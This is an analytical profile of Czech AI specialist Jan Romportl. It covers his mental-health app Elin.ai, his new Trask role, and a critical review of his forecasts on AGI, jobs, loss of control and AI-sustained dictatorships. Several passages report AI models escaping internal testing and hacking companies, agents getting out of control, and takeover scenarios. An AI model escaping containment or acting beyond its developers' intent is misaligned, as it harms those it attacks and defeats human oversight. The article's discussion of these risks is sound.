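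One of Fremuth's examples of AI at O2 was Buddy, an assistant that helps call-centre staff find answers. He said that in testing, new employees with one day's training on Buddy solved problems faster and more accurately than colleagues with a month of traditional training. He gave no figures and didn't say whether Dataclair built Buddy. In September 2026 he moved to PPF's headquarters to lead the use of AI across the group, as PPF (2026) had announced in July.

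### Elin.ai

In 2023 Romportl founded Elin.ai with Petr Stanislav and the psychiatrist and neuroscientist Jiří Horáček. ITKeyMedia's June 2024 report *EUR 600K for Czech Elin.AI to Help GenZ Withstand Mental Health Threats* traces the company to about five years of conversations among the founders about worsening mental health. They first had the whole population in mind, then settled on teenagers and young adults. Romportl, the chief executive, called the product a "cognitive antivirus".

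A user who comes across something upsetting, such as a cruel comment in a group chat, shares a screenshot with the app. A large language model reads the text and its context, then explains what is going on and offers advice in a chat. The app keeps a long-term memory of the user, so later advice can draw on earlier conversations. Romportl said it could learn quite a lot in two weeks from five minutes' use a day. The company planned to let users connect their Instagram accounts from autumn 2024, and Discord and Twitter later, which would let the app learn about them much faster.

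In June 2024, the company announced a €600,000 investment from Presto Ventures, BD Partners and several private investors. About 500 people were testing the app at the time. It came out on Android and iOS that October, according to Silicon Canals. In December, JSK Investments added €420,000. Vestbee's *Czech Gen Z mental health app Elin.ai closes a pre-seed round* (2024) reported on 9 December that the app had 2,000 active users and that the company wanted 5,000 by the end of the year. It is unknown whether the company reached that target, and Brejlová gives no newer figure in her item from November 2026.

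Romportl argued that young people's mental health has got worse, and that they aren't simply more willing to talk about it. He cited sharp rises in suicides and in hospital admissions for self-harm, especially among girls. The rise in suicides is good evidence against the objection that only the stigma has changed. Admissions are weaker evidence, because they can also rise when doctors look for self-harm more often or record it more carefully. Neither figure shows that social media is the cause, which is the part of the argument the app depends on.

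Even if he is right about the cause, the app may not help. The coverage of the two funding rounds mentions no trial of the app's effect on users' mental health. Silicon Canals reports strong weekly retention, but people also keep using apps that do them no good. A proper test would offer Elin.ai to a random half of a group of volunteers and compare the two halves' anxiety or depression some weeks later. The company had enough users for such a trial. With 1,000 people in each half, it would usually detect an average difference as small as about an eighth of a standard deviation.

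More recent evidence on chatbots in general gives some reason to want such a trial. In a June 2026 survey of more than 1,700 people by the Czech agency PAQ Research, 13% said they had put off seeking professional help because of AI, and 8% had changed how they took their medication on its advice (Týden.cz, *Psychologa nahrazuje chatbot. S umělou inteligencí řeší duševní zdraví třetina dospělých Čechů*, 2026). A study covered in tportal's *Istraživanje* (2026) linked the use of chatbots for mental health support to stronger symptoms of depression and anxiety in young adults, but this may only be because people who feel worse are more likely to turn to a chatbot. Neither the survey nor the study was about Elin.ai, which has a psychiatrist among its founders and may or may not be safer than a general chatbot.

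Privacy is the other worry, since the app keeps a record of what frightens and upsets a teenager. The company told ITKeyMedia that it keeps each user's memory separate, lets the user delete it at any time and doesn't use it to train a general model. It planned to let users opt in to help with training, but only by rating whether a reply had been useful. These limits are sensible if the company keeps to them, but they don't cover the other people in a screenshot, who may also be children and haven't consented.

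### Investor, adviser and Trask director

Přemysl Rubeš, the founder of Presto Ventures, the Prague fund that backed Elin.ai, said the investors had no second thoughts because Romportl had worked with the fund for years. Presto normally avoids consumer apps, and Elin.ai was the only one of its roughly 60 startups to get money when it was still just an idea. The investment is therefore much better evidence that Presto trusted Romportl than that the app works. By August 2026, e15 was describing him as the fund's Deep Tech Partner, "deep tech" being startups built on difficult new science or engineering. It is unclear whether he already had that title in 2024 or had any say in the decision to invest.

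He has also advised the management of large companies. Brejlová names CETIN, which runs telecom networks, the sports-results company Livesport, the lottery operator Allwyn and the consultancy Deloitte. She doesn't say when he advised them or on what.

In November 2026 the software company Trask named Romportl its AI and Data Director. He sets the company's direction in both fields and leads its internal AI board. His predecessor, Martin Tomis, had built up Trask's data science team and was leaving to run the company's Swiss branch.

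Part of Romportl's new job is to develop Vela, a platform that uses AI agents to help build business software. An agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task in several steps, such as reading a document, writing a test, running it and correcting the code. Trask already uses Vela on projects for large banking, car and energy companies. The agents help with analysis, testing and documentation, while people are meant to keep control and make the key decisions. How well this works depends on how closely people check the agents' work. Brejlová gives no figures on errors or time saved.

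The move leaves his position at Elin.ai uncertain. In August e15 still called him its head. Three months later Brejlová wrote that he had co-founded the company and that it was still developing its app, but she didn't say whether he would keep running it. He may be doing both jobs or may have handed over the startup without an announcement.

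## What does he say in public about AI, and how well is it supported?

Romportl was already a familiar voice in the Czech debate about AI when he joined Trask. He chairs the advisory board of the Czech Association for Artificial Intelligence, and Brejlová writes that he won an "AI personality of the year" award in the safety category in 2025. She doesn't name the body behind the award, but it was very likely the association. The association presented prizes in ten categories at the Prague Planetarium on 11 November 2025, according to Vrchní soud v Praze's *CENDAI získalo ocenění Projekt roku v soutěži osobnosti.ai* (2025), a press release from Prague's High Court. A jury of twenty and the public chose the winners. If the association did give Romportl his award, he now advises the organisation that honoured him and may have advised it then. The award suggests that Czech AI specialists think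 well of him, but it isn't an independent check on his claims.

Romportl's largest known audience came from *Za Horizont*, a Czech Television podcast that released his episode on 2 September 2026. The podcast's host, Szántó, lists the episode's topics in *Nejsme zákazníci sociálních sítí, ale zboží* as the effects of social-media algorithms on mental health and children's safety, the automation of mental work, and a recent incident in which OpenAI's agents got out of control. Eleven days after the release, Szántó (2026) posted that the episode had reached more than 280,000 people. His figure probably counts YouTube plays, so the number of people may be smaller.

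The timing also helped, because on 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a warning about human extinction. Szántó mentioned the many warnings that followed. According to the AI newsletter Interconnects, the resignation seemed innocuous but set off a far wider debate than even experienced commentators would have predicted.

### How his views have moved since 2018

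Romportl has held his central worry since at least June 2018, when he illustrated it in his slides with a story from Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. A team called Omega, inside a large technology company, secretly builds an AI called Prometheus. Prometheus earns money from small online jobs and the stock market, makes successful films, invents new technology and gradually gains influence over the media and governments. Omega believes throughout that it is in charge, and Romportl ended the story by asking whether it really is. He still opposed banning such research, because he didn't see how humanity would deal with its other existential risks without AI.

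According to AIweb (2025), the Pilsen university's AI site, by January 2025 he was comparing AI to biotechnology and nuclear energy in the *Inside Talks* podcast. In an interview later that year for POSITIV Business & Style's *Umělá inteligence napříč obory* (2025), he warned that people might create a system that can achieve any goal better than they can but doesn't share their values. He complained that developers give enormous attention to what AI can do and much less to alignment, the work of making its values agree with human ones. He also said that the human mind cannot resist social media designed to manipulate it, and gave this as a reason for founding his startup, so he had a commercial interest in that warning.

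His tone was more competitive on 27 March 2025, when he gave a keynote at a conference organised by the Czech association. Technický týdeník's *První obecná AI vznikne už v tomto desetiletí, ale bez Evropy* reports his forecast that the first AGI would probably appear this decade. He defined AGI as a non-biological system that can reach any goal better than a human, which is more demanding than the broad human-level ability many people mean by the term. He argued that whoever had the underlying models, distribution channels and computing power would control it and gain a huge economic and geopolitical advantage.

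He thought Europe had none of these, though it could still excel at AI for healthcare and defence. According to *Zpráva z panelu "AI pro Česko, Česko pro AI"*, a moderator's account of a panel at the conference, he said that pitting the French company Mistral's models against GPT and Claude was like Slovan Liberec playing Arsenal or Barcelona. He wanted Czechs to stop discussing which chatbot writes the best e-mails and work out how to get access to AGI.

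Romportl's position changed mainly on timing between 2018 and 2025. In his 2018 slides, he estimated that the work on an AGI's values would take "20+ years" of research, or until at least 2038. If AGI arrives by 2030, it will come at least eight years before that work is finished. By his own figures, then, he had good reason to become more alarmed. His advice to Europe is awkward given those figures, because countries that hurry to get AGI leave even less time for the research he considers neglected.

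### The forecasts of August 2026

In an interview published by e15 on 23 August 2026, Romportl made four forecasts. The most general was that AI development would keep accelerating for at least the next few years. Within a month, Anthropic's co-founder Dario Amodei called for a slower pace because models were improving at an unprecedented speed, according to Czech Radio's *Zpomalíme tempo vývoje AI modelů?* (2026). Jan Kulveit, who studies systems made up of people and AIs at Prague's Center for Theoretical Study, said in Czech Radio's *Hrozí, že kvůli AI přestanou státy potřebovat své občany* (2026) that AI had solved a famous mathematical problem that people had worked on for 90 years. Both statements fit Romportl's forecast, but neither measures the pace of development, and most of the period it covers is still to come.

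He also expected AI to become an almost flawless and perhaps brilliant programmer "within the next year or two", able to write any code a human has ever written. The two years end in August 2028, so it is too early to judge this prediction.

Trask, which hired him three months later, still expects people to control what its agents do. An almost flawless programmer would need less supervision, but a bank may want a person to be responsible for its software no matter how good the agents become.

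The part about code that humans have already written is a weaker test than it sounds, because models were trained on a lot of that code and employers mostly pay programmers for software that doesn't exist yet.

Romportl forecast large shocks to jobs within three years, with trouble among freelancers as the early warning. Freelancers would plausibly suffer first, because a company can stop ordering translations or illustrations without dismissing anyone, and freelancers often sell the kind of separate, well-defined task that a model can take over. But companies also cut freelance work first in an ordinary downturn, so a fall in orders wouldn't by itself show that AI was the cause or that employees were next.

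Jan Šedivý, an AI researcher in Prague, has given a milder forecast. According to CIIRC CTU's summary, *Jan Šedivý as an expert on ČT24*, he said on Czech Television on 7 March 2026 that he expected a significant effect, with some professions gradually disappearing or changing and new kinds of jobs emerging. Romportl is not alone in expecting faster change, since Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* reported in summer 2026 on an open letter calling for action on possible near-term economic disruption. Romportl's deadline is August 2029, and nobody can yet say whether he or Šedivý is right.

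The last forecast was that the most intelligent third of the population would get most of the productivity gains from AI. Nobody can check this as stated, because it has no date and no measure of intelligence or gains. Fremuth's account of Buddy, the O2 assistant that helped newcomers overtake better-trained colleagues, gives some reason to doubt it. How much a worker gains may also depend on the job and on who owns the company, since an intelligent employee whose output doubles may see little of the extra money.

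### Ten percent and the "psychopathic" AI

A month later Romportl gave an opening speech at the Cerna AI Festival in Ostrava. In Impuls' *Pokud vznikne psychopatická AI, jsme v loji všichni*, published on 26 September 2026, the journalist Darek Štalmach told him that the speech could have frightened many people. Romportl replied that he was used to that. He said that people from Anthropic had recently been posting figures such as a ten percent probability of an irreversible loss of control over AI within the next decade, and that specialists had long made such predictions. Loss of control here means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that shape their future.

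The best-known of those figures came from Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on testing whether its models are aligned. He put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. The Peak's *The AI apocalypse warnings are getting louder* adds that he meant within the next decade. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote more broadly of extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", but The Peak quotes no number from him. Coxon feared that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing to create self-improving systems that humans could lose control of, according to BetaKit's *Are AI labs “gambling with our lives”?*. Romportl may have combined Hubinger's number with Coxon's worry, or had another post in mind.

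If he did mix them up, the mistake made the claim milder. People could lose control of AI and survive, but AI could hardly kill everyone while people were still able to stop it, unless someone deliberately used it as a weapon. Anyone who accepts Hubinger's number should therefore probably put the chance of losing control above ten percent. The difference still matters to an audience trying to understand what Anthropic's researchers believe. So does Hubinger's view that the current risks were low, which Maxwell (2026) reports in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*.

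The probability is a judgement rather than a measurement. It deserves some weight because these researchers can see models before the public does, but there is no record of past cases to check it against. Some Czechs also question the companies' motives. The science journalist Petr Koubský told Czech Radio that the safety risks were clear, but he thought that stock-market plans lay behind Amodei's call to slow down. That motive does not fit Coxon well, since he gave up his job. In Czech Radio's *Varování před zdivočelou AI?* (2026), a digital anthropologist also urged people to be more critical of developers.

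There is better evidence for smaller failures of control. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped internal testing and hacked companies, in cases that came to light in July 2026. The OpenAI case is probably the one Romportl discussed on the podcast. The models did things their developers had not intended, outside the environment meant to contain them. But people found out and could still intervene, which they could not do after an irreversible loss of control. The incidents make his warning more credible, but they don't help much in estimating whether the chance of such a loss is one percent or fifty.

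The phrase "psychopathic AI" comes from the interview's headline, in which Romportl warns that everyone would be in deep trouble if one emerged, but that there is still a chance. He probably means the system he described to POSITIV Business & Style, which is better than people at reaching its goals and indifferent to theirs. The comparison works in one respect, because a psychopath can understand other people's feelings well and use that understanding against them. It is misleading if listeners imagine cruelty or a disordered personality, because a system with a badly chosen goal could do the same damage without either. The word also doesn't indicate how much power the system has. A callous chatbot that can only write to one person is much less dangerous than one that runs a company's computers, and "everyone" is in trouble only if the system is both very capable and hard to switch off.

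### Could AI make a dictatorship permanent?

Romportl gave Impuls another warning, which he called new. AI can reinforce totalitarian regimes so that they no longer suffer from their inability to innovate, he said, and if such a regime arises somewhere, AI can stabilise it permanently. With its unstated steps filled in, the argument goes like this:

1. Totalitarian regimes are bad at innovation.
2. This weakness eventually brings them down.
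3. AI can do the innovating for them.
4. Nothing else would bring them down.

History partly supports the claim that such regimes innovate badly. The Soviet Union fell behind in computers and consumer goods, but it launched the first satellite and the first human into space. A dictatorship can put its best scientists on a few large projects, but it has more trouble with the many small improvements that depend on people reporting problems and competing with established producers.

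It is less clear that regimes fall for this reason. The Soviet collapse is the best example of such a fall, although national movements and Gorbachev's reforms also played a large part. North Korea has lasted since 1948 despite a very poor economy. Nazi Germany had the most advanced rockets in the world when it lost the war.

The idea that AI could supply the missing innovation has become more plausible now that AI has solved a famous mathematical problem. But a regime would need a strong model, and Romportl said in March 2025 that this requires computing power and underlying models that even the European Union lacked. A small dictatorship would have to rent them from a foreign supplier, who could cut it off. Its rivals would have AI too. If stagnation is dangerous because freer countries pull ahead, AI would help the regime only by narrowing that gap, and it could just as easily widen it.

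The claim of permanence is the hardest to defend. Regimes also end through coups, lost wars, quarrels over succession and mass protest, and a steady supply of inventions doesn't prevent a coup. Kulveit makes a related argument in the same Czech Radio podcast that deals with this better. He warns that states may stop needing their citizens and become less democratic. Governments have so far depended on people to work, pay taxes and serve as soldiers and police, and people can refuse. If machines did most of this, strikes and mutinies would lose much of their force, which would protect a ruler even in a country that produced no inventions.

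Romportl's two warnings are also in tension. AI can keep a dictator in power forever only if it goes on obeying him or his successors, but if developers in California may lose control of their systems, so may he. Both outcomes are possible, but the more likely one is, the less likely the other is. The more modest claim that AI could help some regimes last longer is reasonable, but the evidence falls well short of supporting "permanently".

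### The case that machines won't take over

The philosopher Barry Smith of the University at Buffalo rejects the idea of a machine takeover. His keynote lecture at a Prague conference in 2024 draws on *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, his book with Jobst Landgrebe, and its abstract appears in PhilEvents' *Will Machines Rule the World?* Smith argues that to take over the world, a machine would need something like a human will, with intentions, motivations and desires. Machines can imitate a will only in closed systems such as games, which have fixed rules and a fixed space of moves. AlphaGo, the program that beat human masters at Go, seems to want to win only because a computer can assign a mathematical reward to every move and play millions of games against itself. Smith holds that this method can never work in human life, which is an open system.

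In his 2018 slides, Romportl treated a future AGI as a living system that would maintain and reproduce itself and continually rewrite its software and hardware. Smith fundamentally disagrees and thinks this sort of view misunderstands both computers and biology.

Smith is right that games are unusually easy to score. Nobody can write down a formula for a good life or a just society, which is also why Romportl worries about an AI's values. But AlphaGo needed less scoring than Smith suggests, because its training rewarded it only for the result of the whole game, and it learned to estimate the value of single moves from that. Developers can train agents in a similar way on any task whose result they can check, such as whether a program passes its tests. The models that escaped testing and hacked companies were also acting far outside any game with a fixed set of moves. Running a country for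 years against people who resist is much harder, and no AI has done anything like it. That is a reason to doubt that a takeover is near, but it doesn't prove Smith's claim that one can never happen.

A takeover may not require a will. In an essay published with the conference invitation in the Karel Čapek Center's *Will Machines Rule the World?*, David Černý and Jiří Wiedermann write that an AI fixated on a task might destroy humanity without wanting to, much as people who build a dam seldom consider an ant colony. They then dismiss the fear partly because AI has no will or intentions, which doesn't answer that scenario. They also rely on developers' assurances that the models of the GPT-4 era were fully under human control and couldn't suddenly start disobeying. The escapes of July 2026 count heavily against extending that assurance to newer systems. Their objection to a six-month pause,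 that rival states would not stop, has held up better. In September 2026, Koubský similarly doubted that American companies would reach an agreement with each other, let alone with China.

No Czech critic seems to have answered Romportl by name, although several prominent researchers disagree with him in general. Tomáš Mikolov, who was working on neural networks at the Prague institute CIIRC CTU, does not see AI as a threat, according to an interviewer's summary quoted by the institute. CIIRC CTU's *Why not be afraid of artificial intelligence?* describes a conference on why people should not fear AI, which the institute co-hosted on 27 November 2024. One of the conference's main organisers, the institute's founder Vladimír Mařík, was a panellist at the March 2025 event where Romportl gave his keynote. The moderator's account of that panel mentions no dispute between them.
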